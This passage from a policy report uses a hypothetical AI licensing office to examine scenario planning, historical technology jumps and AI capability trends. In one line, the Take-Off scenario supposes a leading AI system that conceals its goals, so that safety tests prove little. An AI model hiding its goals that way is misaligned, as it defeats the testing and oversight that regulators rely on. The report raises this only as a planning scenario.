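The ANC government that took office in 1994 kept strict control of its spending. Trevor Manuel, a Mont Fleur participant who became finance minister, said in 2000, "It's not a straight line from Mont Fleur to our current policy", but he thought a fair amount of that policy went back to Mont Fleur.

This account comes from Kahane, who ran the meetings. He mentions other explanations, including the economic consensus of the time and the long tenures of Manuel and the central bank governor. Critics called the analysis superficial, and many on the left thought its fiscal conservatism was wrong. *Transformative scenario planning* (Kahane, 2012) reports that some later teams that used the method changed their situation and others failed.

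Mont Fleur is weaker evidence for planning around a single vision than people sometimes assume. The team did not set out to agree on one. It developed Flight of the Flamingos alongside three warning scenarios, one of which had the greatest effect. The exercise also addressed the problem of control by including people who would soon hold power, which few governments can copy. A British exercise on AI could invite ministers and hospital managers, but it would struggle to recruit the people who decide when American and Chinese companies release their systems.

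### Pursuing an outcome in every scenario

GO-Science now recommends using backcasting and stress testing together. In its June 2026 guidance, it tells departments to describe the future they want for AI, work backwards from 2030 to map the steps towards it, and separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence. Departments may describe either a single vision or outcomes they want in all five scenarios.

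The second option lets a department set a goal without assuming that one particular future will happen. It can decide, for example, that people who lose their jobs to AI should find comparable work within a year, and then ask what this would take in Slow Burn and in Take-Off. The guidance is a little inconsistent, because the only output it lists for backcasting is a shared 2030 vision with a roadmap. A department that follows it quickly could still end up with a single path.

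Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, combined the two methods to study the future of Europe's fresh water. Participants wrote four exploratory scenarios and then had to treat them as fixed conditions that they could not influence. Within each scenario, they built a timeline towards a desirable future and identified obstacles and opportunities along the way. Comparing the four timelines produced 15 elements that could work in every scenario.

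The participants were satisfied overall but more critical of the backcasting and its results than of the scenarios. Only 13 of them filled in the questionnaire, immediately after the last workshop, so their answers are some evidence of how the exercise felt but not of whether the 15 elements would improve a river.

### One licensing policy, planned twice

Suppose the officials designing the AI licensing office choose a desired future that resembles Augmented Growth, in which allied countries share safety standards. Working backwards from 2030, they might write this plan:

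- **2030:** a licence from any allied country is valid in all of them.
- **2029:** the allies adopt a common set of safety tests.
- **2028:** the office tries out draft tests with willing developers.
- **2027:** Parliament passes a law that ties licences to the common tests, and talks with the allies begin.

This plan is economical because developers face one set of tests and the office can stay small while allies share the work. But the law is the only part of the plan that Britain fully controls. In the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, which have the lowest score for global cooperation, the common tests would probably never be developed, and the law would refer to a standard that did not exist.

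Now suppose the officials choose an outcome to pursue in every scenario: hospitals, power companies and other essential services keep running when an AI system fails or proves unsafe. Each scenario makes different demands:

- In **Slow Burn**, services give AI little autonomy, so a few inspectors and an occasional drill may be enough.
- In **Open Frontier**, a hospital may run an open-weight model that a licence for developers would not reach. The legal duty has to fall on the hospital.
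- In **Augmented Growth**, the office can rely on the allies' tests, and services rarely need their backup arrangements.
- In **Transformation Economy**, two American companies supply the leading systems and could refuse British conditions. The government's best leverage may be its own contracts with them.
- In **Take-Off**, the leading system conceals its goals, so passing a test proves little. Services must have kept enough trained staff to work without it.

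Requiring essential services to maintain a way of working without AI helps in all five scenarios, although in Take-Off it would limit only some of the damage. The first plan does not include this requirement.

| | Single vision | One outcome in every scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main legal duty | AI developers | Hospitals, power companies and other essential services |
| Where the tests come from | The allies | The office, or the allies if they agree |
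| Main effort before 2030 | Negotiation and shared tests | Inspections, drills and backup staff |
| If the allies do not agree | Licences have no standard behind them | The duty on services still applies |
| If the desired future arrives | Low costs and one set of tests | Services have paid for backups they rarely use |

The single-vision plan is better if the future it aims for comes about. Its negotiations might also make shared standards more likely, whereas a government that only prepares its own hospitals doesn't change the international situation.

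The officials can combine much of the two approaches by starting the negotiations, putting the duty on essential services into the first law, and letting the office use its own tests until common ones exist. Allowing interim tests has few drawbacks and removes the worst failure of the single-vision plan. The officials would still have to divide a limited budget between negotiators, inspectors and backup staff, and the split will depend on how much influence they think Britain has over its allies.

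## How often does technology change abruptly?

A licensing office that can grow at short notice has to keep legal powers and trained people in reserve, which costs money even if nothing unusual happens. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends partly on how often technologies depart from their past trends. History provides a rough estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as a departure.

### Kinds of break

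Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt (2005), in *The future shocks*, divide discontinuities into abrupt and gradual ones. The 1973 oil embargo was abrupt, while the move from letters to email was gradual but still left postal services with a different business from the one they had planned for.

The American science-policy scholar Harvey Brooks proposed a different typology in 1986, based on how people come to be surprised. His categories were unexpected single events, sharp breaks in long-term trends, and new information that suddenly enters political awareness. In the third case, the technology may not have changed. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons for about four decades when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. An AI system could similarly have a dangerous ability for months before a test reveals it, and the licensing office would experience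 the discovery as a sudden event.

Some researchers also describe "hidden" discontinuities, which can arise when several unspectacular trends combine. Suppose speech synthesis gets a little better each year, computing gets a little cheaper, and people post more recordings of themselves online. A bank that watches each trend separately may see nothing alarming until criminals can cheaply imitate any customer's voice over the phone.

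### Measuring a jump in years

Gradual and hidden breaks are hard to count because nobody can say exactly when they happened. Sudden jumps are easier. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

**size in years = (value achieved − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate**

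In AI Impacts' example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, so it should now be at 610. Instead, a new development takes it to 800, which is 190 units above the prediction, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings. If something that has been doubling every two years grows eightfold in the next two, it has doubled three times instead of once, so it is two doublings, or four years, ahead of the trend.

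The size of a technological jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, can depend heavily on whether the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential curve. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On an exponential curve, the earlier trend is one doubling every 500 years, so the bomb's 11 or so further doublings amount to a jump of some 5,600 years (AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000). A straight line through the same rough figures would give three million years.

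Nuclear weapons were a huge jump by any of these calculations, but whether other cases count as jumps depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a proxy, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. Nuño Sempere, who studied ship sizes independently, also concludes in *Discontinuous Progress* that whether a point is a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate the past.

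The number of years can also be large just because the old trend was slow. If a technology has barely improved for a millennium, a modest improvement may equal centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, many of them from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora. It looked for data on each and ended up with 38 trends in 21 case studies. It called a jump moderate if it was 10 to 100 years ahead of the old trend, and large if it was at least 100 years ahead. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. This judgment was subjective, but it was necessary because some of the data were sparse. The figures for book production, for example, come at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so an apparent jump of a century may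 be noise.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | What it improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
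| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
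| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These jumps had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered physical process and required an enormous investment. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, may have needed no breakthrough. Grace suggests that armies could have built something like it earlier, but had no reason to want a gun with a small payload and poor accuracy until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

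The transatlantic flight is a more useful example for a planner because it came from steady progress. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes then improved quickly, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, planes were about four times as fast as ships.

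Someone tracking aircraft range and speed could have predicted that jump. Grace makes the same point about missiles. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons delivery.

Many famous inventions did not produce a jump. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its previous trend. Telecommunications bandwidth and the energy of particle accelerators grew smoothly. AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no ten-year jump in either. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin, did not produce one.

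### What the counts can support

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as at best an upper bound for technology in general, since it chose trends that someone already suspected had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a broader sample of 50 technologies and counts 12 with "big" discontinuities. If a third of those held up under closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%. The essay argues that even this may be too high.

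The ten events are not independent either. Four of them made it faster to get a message, a passenger or a weapon across the Atlantic. The sample also includes many measures of isolated product features, such as the size of a ship, rather than of how well a technology does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

Other errors would lead the study to undercount abrupt changes. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that the researchers left out many suggested cases because they could not find data, and that they followed some trends for only a short period. After the study, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, but still not very common.

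Large, robust jumps happened about once per trend per thousand years. This rate is a poor guide to the next decade, because some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps happened after 1800. The share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps is more informative, and it averaged 14%.

Fifteen of the study's 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. A change of rate can matter more than the jump that accompanies it. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft was only 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956, but airspeed records then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

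Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. For example, nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years. Still, the link gives planners a reason not to assume that the old trend will resume after a jump.

A ten-year threshold is almost useless for AI. AI Impacts classed progress in computer chess as smooth even though one program was four years ahead of the trend in 2008. The licensing office is supposed to be set up in less than four years, and even a one-year lead could make its first rules obsolete before they came into force.

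### Did AI jump in 2024?

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI system's scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect rapid accelerations. The method does not use systems' release dates, so it does not build in a smooth trend. The scale is arbitrary, but Epoch AI designed it so that a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

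The obvious candidate for a jump is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has the numbers needed to check whether a jump occurred then.

GPT-4 scored 125.80 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 in June 2024, a gain of about 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the score would have reached about 130.8 by the day o1-preview came out. Instead, o1-preview scored 135.24, which put it about 1.4 years ahead of that trend.

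However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not the best model at the time. In the same table, Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 132.32 in May 2024. Drawing the old trend through Gemini instead raises the rate to 5.4 points a year and nearly eliminates the jump:

| Old trend runs from GPT-4 to | Points a year | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1-mini (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
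| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 16 months ahead | 21 months ahead | 39 months ahead |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4 | 3 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 15 months ahead |

Even 5.4 may be too low, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. A trend that starts from GPT-4 therefore begins with a plateau. When Epoch AI included models going back to December 2021, it found that before 2024 the best score had been rising by 8.3 points a year. o1-preview would fall about three points below a line that started at GPT-4 and rose at that rate.

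The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7, and its range for GPT-4 is wider. The index does not give good evidence that o1-preview was a jump.

The evidence for a change in slope is better. The lead over the old trend grew between September and December in both rows of the table, as expected if the trend had become faster. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record-setting models released up to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. Two lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of resamples of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity.

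The speed-up itself is much more certain than its size or date. Epoch's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch also did not compare its two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, so the data could reflect either a break in 2024 or progress that had been accelerating all along. These two possibilities would suggest different forecasts for 2027.

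### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analyses their logarithms.

On this measure, o1-preview was not a jump either. In the METR figures that Epoch reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.7 minutes and o1-preview 22.2 minutes. These figures put o1-preview about three weeks behind the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch did find a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024, but it was smaller and later than the one in Epoch's own index.

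METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the British "progress continues" trajectory, AI systems can complete some month-long projects, or about 160 hours of work. Getting there from a horizon of 16 hours requires a little over three doublings, which would take about 10 months at the fastest of the three rates, 14 at the middle one and 21 at the slowest. An official who knew only that "AI is improving exponentially" could not tell whether the licensing law had to pass in this session of Parliament or the next.

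METR's latest time horizons reach about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia's summary, but METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. The series might therefore not show a jump in AI progress if one happened now.

Globaia also reports a newer METR estimate, from 5 November 2026, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A possible cause is AI systems' growing role in AI research. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, partly because the evidence includes unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders cannot yet check the estimate, but it is a reason to take a second change of slope seriously.

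### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest recent gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which software (the "harness") connected it to the test.

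ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the score to use for comparing models, because it comes from the standard harness the foundation uses for every company's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9%, which comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in memory. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*, a software vendor's article, points out that preserving a model's reasoning between steps may reflect how customers use it. But OpenAI's chart compares the 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

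From March to July, the best score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month, so at that rate it would have reached about 40% in early September. By this rough calculation, Astra was about three months ahead of the trend on the standard harness and about eight months ahead on the other. Both estimates are weak, because the trend rests on two points and a percentage cannot keep rising in a straight line. The first point was also close to zero, where a test cannot distinguish a model that can almost solve a puzzle from one that is far from solving it.

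Astra's advance looks much less abrupt on broader measures. On another composite index, published by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored four points higher than OpenAI's previous leading model and ranked second to a model from Anthropic. Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI score of 167. GPT-5 had scored 150 about thirteen months earlier, and at the trend rate of 15.5 points a year, the expected score was between 166 and 167. A model can therefore make a large jump on one test while staying almost exactly on the general trend.

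The difference AI Impacts describes between isolated features and overall performance fits this pattern. Averaging many tests smooths out jumps in individual tests. This helps in judging the overall pace but can hide a jump in the one ability a regulator cares about. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor scored 78.5%. An office that licensed models by their score on a general index would treat this jump as an ordinary year's progress.

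### From capability to social effect

A jump in capability may have little effect on society, at least for a while. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend, but it worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. For any message longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* describes a very wide range of uses for the laser that accumulated over the 30 years after its invention.

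The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the transformation of society to come long after the technical capability. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of that gap may come from how the questions were worded, since Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

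Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the institute tried six models on tasks from its own staff in November 2026. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI.

The lag may not last, because social effects can have their own thresholds. Suppose an AI system gets steadily better at processing insurance claims, but an insurer still needs a person to check every decision until the error rate falls below one in a thousand. Years of improvement would change few jobs, and then a small further gain could let the insurer remove most of its checkers at once. The licensing office could receive several years' worth of applications in one spring even if capability had risen exactly on trend.

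## Where does scenario planning itself assume stable trends?

Planners turned to scenarios because forecasts fail when a trend breaks, but scenario writers also treat some things as stable. They hold predetermined elements fixed, work from a finite list of drivers, discard combinations that look implausible, often describe a single end year, and expect to use the finished set for several years. They couldn't complete a set of scenarios without simplifications like these, but each one can reintroduce the assumption that the old trend will continue.

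### The evidence for continuity bias

Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, use the term "continuity bias" for the tendency to include only futures that grow gradually out of present patterns. They were writing about the big international assessments of climate, energy and biodiversity, which they compared with an older set of scenarios. In 1995, an international team called the Global Scenario Group had begun sorting possible futures into three families:

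- **Conventional Worlds:** today's dominant values and institutions persist, with or without strong environmental policy.
- **Barbarization:** crises get out of control and lead to authoritarian rule or outright collapse.
- **Great Transitions:** societies respond to crises by changing their values and institutions.

Raskin and Swart argue that mainstream assessments generally stay within Conventional Worlds. For example, some climate scenarios include very high greenhouse gas emissions, but their models leave out the damage that severe warming could do to the economies producing those emissions.

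*Global Discontinuity* (2023), which Raskin wrote with six colleagues, traces the problem through fifty years of global scenarios. Some early scenarios described large changes in society. In the 1980s, analysts turned to generally smooth forecasts for single sectors, such as population and energy. In 2000, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published emissions scenarios that explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. When researchers designed the next generation of climate scenarios in the 2010s, some asked to include unexpectedly fast technological change or radical political change, but these requests went largely unheeded.

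The paper names four causes:

- **Philosophy.** Analysts assume that change is gradual, or hope that shocks will average out in the long run.
- **Scientific caution.** Researchers have learned to demand strong evidence for unusual claims, and a future that breaks with the past can't supply any yet.
- **Politics.** Governments take part in many assessments and have to agree on the result, so cautious officials narrow the range.
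- **Mathematics.** The standard models use equations fitted to the past, which cannot represent a society whose structure has changed.

The political cause is the easiest to check, because governments were more closely involved in some assessments than in others. Keeping them at a distance evidently doesn't remove the bias toward smooth paths. In the IPCC's 2000 scenarios, the need for consensus ruled out even imaginative titles. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which governments did not run, had more freedom but still focused on smooth paths, as did the climate scenarios of the 2010s, which came from a less formal process.

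The four causes come from the writers' collective experience, not from a count of how many scenario studies contain a discontinuity. The only scenarios that fully pass their test are those of the Global Scenario Group, to which Raskin belonged. The criticism has some outside support, since van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt found that discontinuity has a generally negative connotation for scenario developers. It may also apply less to other fields. Two reviewers of the 2023 paper pointed out that it has little on business and military planners, who perhaps give more attention to surprises.

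Recent AI scenarios don't show the bias in this simple form. The British set and the Centre for Future Generations' set both include a future in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Both sets still assume stable trends, but in less obvious places.

### Trends that every scenario shares

A predetermined element is fixed only while the system that produces it stays the same. Heavy rain on the upper Ganges will reach Benares about a week later, unless someone has built a dam since the last flood. The data centres in the licensing example similarly depend on a steady supply of chips. GO-Science notes that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and in its Open Frontier scenario a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power. A data centre's computing capacity is therefore not predetermined until its chips have arrived, even if the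 building is.

The more disruptive British scenarios also depend on several trends continuing. An annex lists what has to be true in the scenarios with higher adoption and job losses:

- Investment in computing infrastructure accelerates around the world.
- The total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially.
- Training becomes more efficient at its historic exponential rate.
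- Using AI for a job becomes significantly cheaper than employing a person.
- Britain keeps its access to the leading models.

GO-Science calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends more work on them, but officials who read only the narratives could easily miss them. The Take-Off scenario relies on chips and training methods improving much as they did before, even though it looks like a complete break with the past. If the supply of computing power stopped growing in 2028, the most disruptive scenarios could all become unlikely for the same reason. A department that had counted them as separate futures would have a less varied set of scenarios than it thought.

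All five scenarios also share a trend in adoption: even the lowest score means that people use AI widely, so none of the scenarios includes people largely giving it up. Suppose an AI system corrupts the payment records of several banks, and hospitals and power companies respond by switching off similar systems. The licensing office would suddenly have to decide when those systems could be switched back on, and none of the scenarios would have prepared it for that.

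To test such assumptions, GO-Science recommends introducing shocks into the scenarios. It distinguishes three kinds, and each can be adapted to the licensing office:

| Kind of shock | GO-Science's example | A version for the licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that planners expect to work fails | Governments and developers agree on checks, but nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses | A licensed system causes harm through an ability that the tests did not cover |
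| A trend that planners expect to continue stops | One developer gains a lead, and the big technology companies fail to catch up | The office has nothing comparable against which to judge the leading system |
| An event that planners do not expect happens | Countries everywhere support the same safety standards | Britain has just written incompatible standards into law |

For each shock, officials ask whether it makes some scenarios more likely, how it changes conditions in their sector, and which preparations would help. The shock in the last row is good news, which can also upset a plan.

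The second kind of shock is the one that tests predetermined elements, but a group will usually think only of trends it already doubts. A more mechanical approach is to list everything that moves in the same direction in all the scenarios, then reverse each item in turn. For the British set, that list would include rising capability, rising adoption and continued international competition.

### Drivers that nobody listed

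A set of scenarios can vary only the factors its writers thought of. *Global Discontinuity* criticises the two-axis method for this reason. Changing one or two factors around a single baseline cannot describe a society that works differently. The paper recommends that scenario writers also consider values, power structures, collective action and cultural change, and that they involve people from more disciplines and backgrounds.

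More axes help, but a scenario set can still leave out important factors. The British set's six uncertainties do not include public trust, although GO-Science says it could be one of the most important influences on adoption. Trust does appear in stories such as Slow Burn, where public opposition deters some organisations from using AI. But because the team did not vary trust separately, officials cannot see what would happen if people rejected systems that were both capable and secure.

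One way to consider events outside the list is to add wild cards, which are improbable events with large consequences, to a finished scenario and see what changes. *Global Discontinuity* gives several examples. Pedde and colleagues added wild cards, including a global pandemic and the collapse of the internet, to the smooth climate scenarios of the 2010s. Spangenberg and colleagues introduced shocks to show the limits of straight-line extrapolation. Hughes and colleagues estimated how improbable surprises would affect population, the economy and energy.

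The licensing office could try this with Slow Burn, where cutting technical staff after progress slows looks sensible. GO-Science observes that slow progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised later, because developers who reach the limits of current systems will look for new designs. Suppose planners add an event in which a developer finds such a design in 2029. If the office had cut its technical staff, it would receive its hardest applications yet when it had the fewest people to assess them.

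Planners can make wild cards too easy by assuming that the system will recover. If the internet collapses for a month and everything then returns to normal, they have tested a disturbance rather than a discontinuity, which would leave the system working differently. After adding the event, they should check which of their predetermined elements no longer hold.

Wild cards still require somebody to think of the event. Derbyshire and Wright, two scholars of scenario planning, suggest reasoning backwards from an extreme outcome instead. This resembles backcasting, except that nobody has to want the outcome. For the licensing office, it might go like this:

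1. **Choose an extreme outcome.** Every hospital in a region loses its main AI system for a week.
2. **Find several ways it could happen.** Criminals attack the system, a foreign government cuts off access, the supplier goes bankrupt, or the licensing office itself suspends the licence after a failed safety test.
3. **Look for a common weakness.** In every case, the hospitals depend on one supplier and no longer have staff who can work without its system.
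4. **Deal with that weakness.** The hospitals keep a second supplier or maintain a way of working without AI.

The last step would also help if the outcome came about in a fifth way that nobody had considered. Unlike reasoning forwards, this approach can succeed without a fairly complete list of causes. It works less well for outcomes whose causes have no common weakness. It also has no natural stopping point, because people can imagine far more disasters than a government can afford to prepare for.

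### Futures that the checks remove

Scenario planners are right to remove combinations that are logically impossible, such as a world with only one AI developer and five competing ones. But they reject many others because of how people and institutions have usually behaved, as when the Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race without automated AI research. These patterns can break like any other trend, and planners who remove every future in which they break are assuming that they will hold.

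The British method gives regularities a similar role. GO-Science describes how its uncertainties tend to affect one another. For instance, higher capability tends to mean lower security because safety measures usually lag behind. The descriptions often allow exceptions. Developing highly capable systems could drive an arms race but could also mobilise cooperation, though Take-Off includes only the arms race.

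An easy remedy is for the team to record why it rejected each combination. It can permanently discard combinations that contradict themselves and list the rest separately, each with the assumption that excluded it. If governments began an arms race before anyone had automated AI research, the team would know which futures to bring back. It could also keep an odd future in the main set and note how surprised people would be if it happened, an approach known as potential surprise.

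A consistency check can also pass a scenario that is inconsistent. The British team's original scenario about mass job losses gave adoption a score of 3 out of 5. In 2026, the team raised it to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The original version had passed a check of every outcome against every other, which shows only that the people checking it did not see a problem at the time.

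### When the end year hides the path

A description of a single year can hide how soon a change will arrive. The British set's figures on AI time horizons show why this matters.

GO-Science says in an annex that these horizons double about every seven months, but it says in the introduction that the horizon at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. At the annex's rate, the horizon would have reached only 39 minutes.

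The March 2024 starting date is accurate, but it makes growth look faster than an earlier date would. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released that month, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR (2026) gives almost the same figure, 3.5 minutes, for the original GPT-4, which came out a year earlier, so the best horizon had barely changed in that time. Starting from GPT-4 spreads the increase over 35 months and gives a doubling time of about four and a half months.

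The end point also depends on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released in the same month and had a horizon of about six and a half hours, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months from March 2024. No reasonable choice of dates or models within this period gives a doubling time of seven months.

The seven-month doubling time is an average that goes back to 2019. The METR paper that GO-Science cites for it, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among others, adds that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible new doubling time at four months. GO-Science repeated the average without mentioning the possible acceleration. Using a long average is defensible if nobody knows whether a recent acceleration will last, but the choice determines what counts as normal progress, and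 therefore what the labels "slows", "continues" and "takes off" mean.

The "progress continues" trajectory includes tasks of "a month or longer", which start at about 167 working hours, or 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. The horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in spring 2027 if each takes four.

Both dates are well before 2030. By January 2030, the horizon would be more than seven working months at the slower rate and about twenty working years at the faster one. Both count as "a month or longer", but they would probably require very different licensing laws.

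GO-Science states the main caveats to these dates, and they are large. The benchmark covers particular kinds of task at partial reliability, and a good score does not imply the same autonomy in the real world. It is most informative about structured work such as software engineering, where a computer can check the answer. It does not directly measure messier work or how quickly people will adopt AI. GO-Science therefore based its trajectories on several kinds of evidence and expert judgement, and says they are not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark.

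According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the benchmark's human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an experienced employee who already knows the project. AI performance also drops substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

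Most of these caveats imply later dates. For example, if the tasks AI systems can complete in real work are only one-eighth as long as those they can complete on the benchmark, the systems need three more doublings to make up the difference. That adds 21 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Requiring a higher success rate has the same effect. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its horizon at 50%. METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling times can be used for both:

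| Success rate and horizon in February 2026 | Month-long tasks if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Month-long tasks if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 12 hours | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| 80%, from 1 hour 10 minutes | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |

The 80% row is probably the fairer comparison, since AI systems in the "progress continues" trajectory rarely make errors. On that row, the trajectory almost exactly matches a seven-month doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, it describes 2028 better than 2030. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so AI would take longer to reach the trajectory's level in some kinds of work at either rate. The label "continues" may be right, but readers cannot check it without knowing which success rate, kind of work and doubling time the team had in mind.

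The same problem affects the "progress slows" trajectory, in which AI systems in 2030 can do software tasks that would take an experienced person days. A 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate is a day and a half of work, so AI systems had nearly reached that level in software before GO-Science published the trajectory. At an 80% success rate, their horizon was still several doublings short.

Adding dates to the path to 2030 would fix much of this. Each scenario could include the dates when AI systems first complete day-long, week-long and month-long tasks, and the success rate for each. The licensing office could compare those dates with the time it needs to pass a law. The British narratives already contain a few dates. In Transformation Economy, for example, AI can do most remote work from 2029, which leaves little time before the scenario ends.

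A scenario that describes only its end year can also leave out the worst part of a change. *Global Discontinuity* describes a discontinuity as two fairly stable periods separated by a chaotic reorganisation. A country might have low unemployment in 2026 and again in 2035, with three years of very high unemployment in between. The paper reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, many scenario analysts decided that short-lived events would not much affect long-term patterns. Governments would still have to manage those events even if the analysts were right.

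### How quickly a set goes out of date

By the time GO-Science published its 2023 scenarios, the best time horizon had grown from about 4 minutes to an hour or more. The team tried to make the second set of scenarios last longer by focusing on outcomes in 2030 rather than on particular models. That seems sensible, since many of the original themes survived, but the team rewrote every narrative and all the evidence behind them.

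An annex to the 2026 report compares the two sets:

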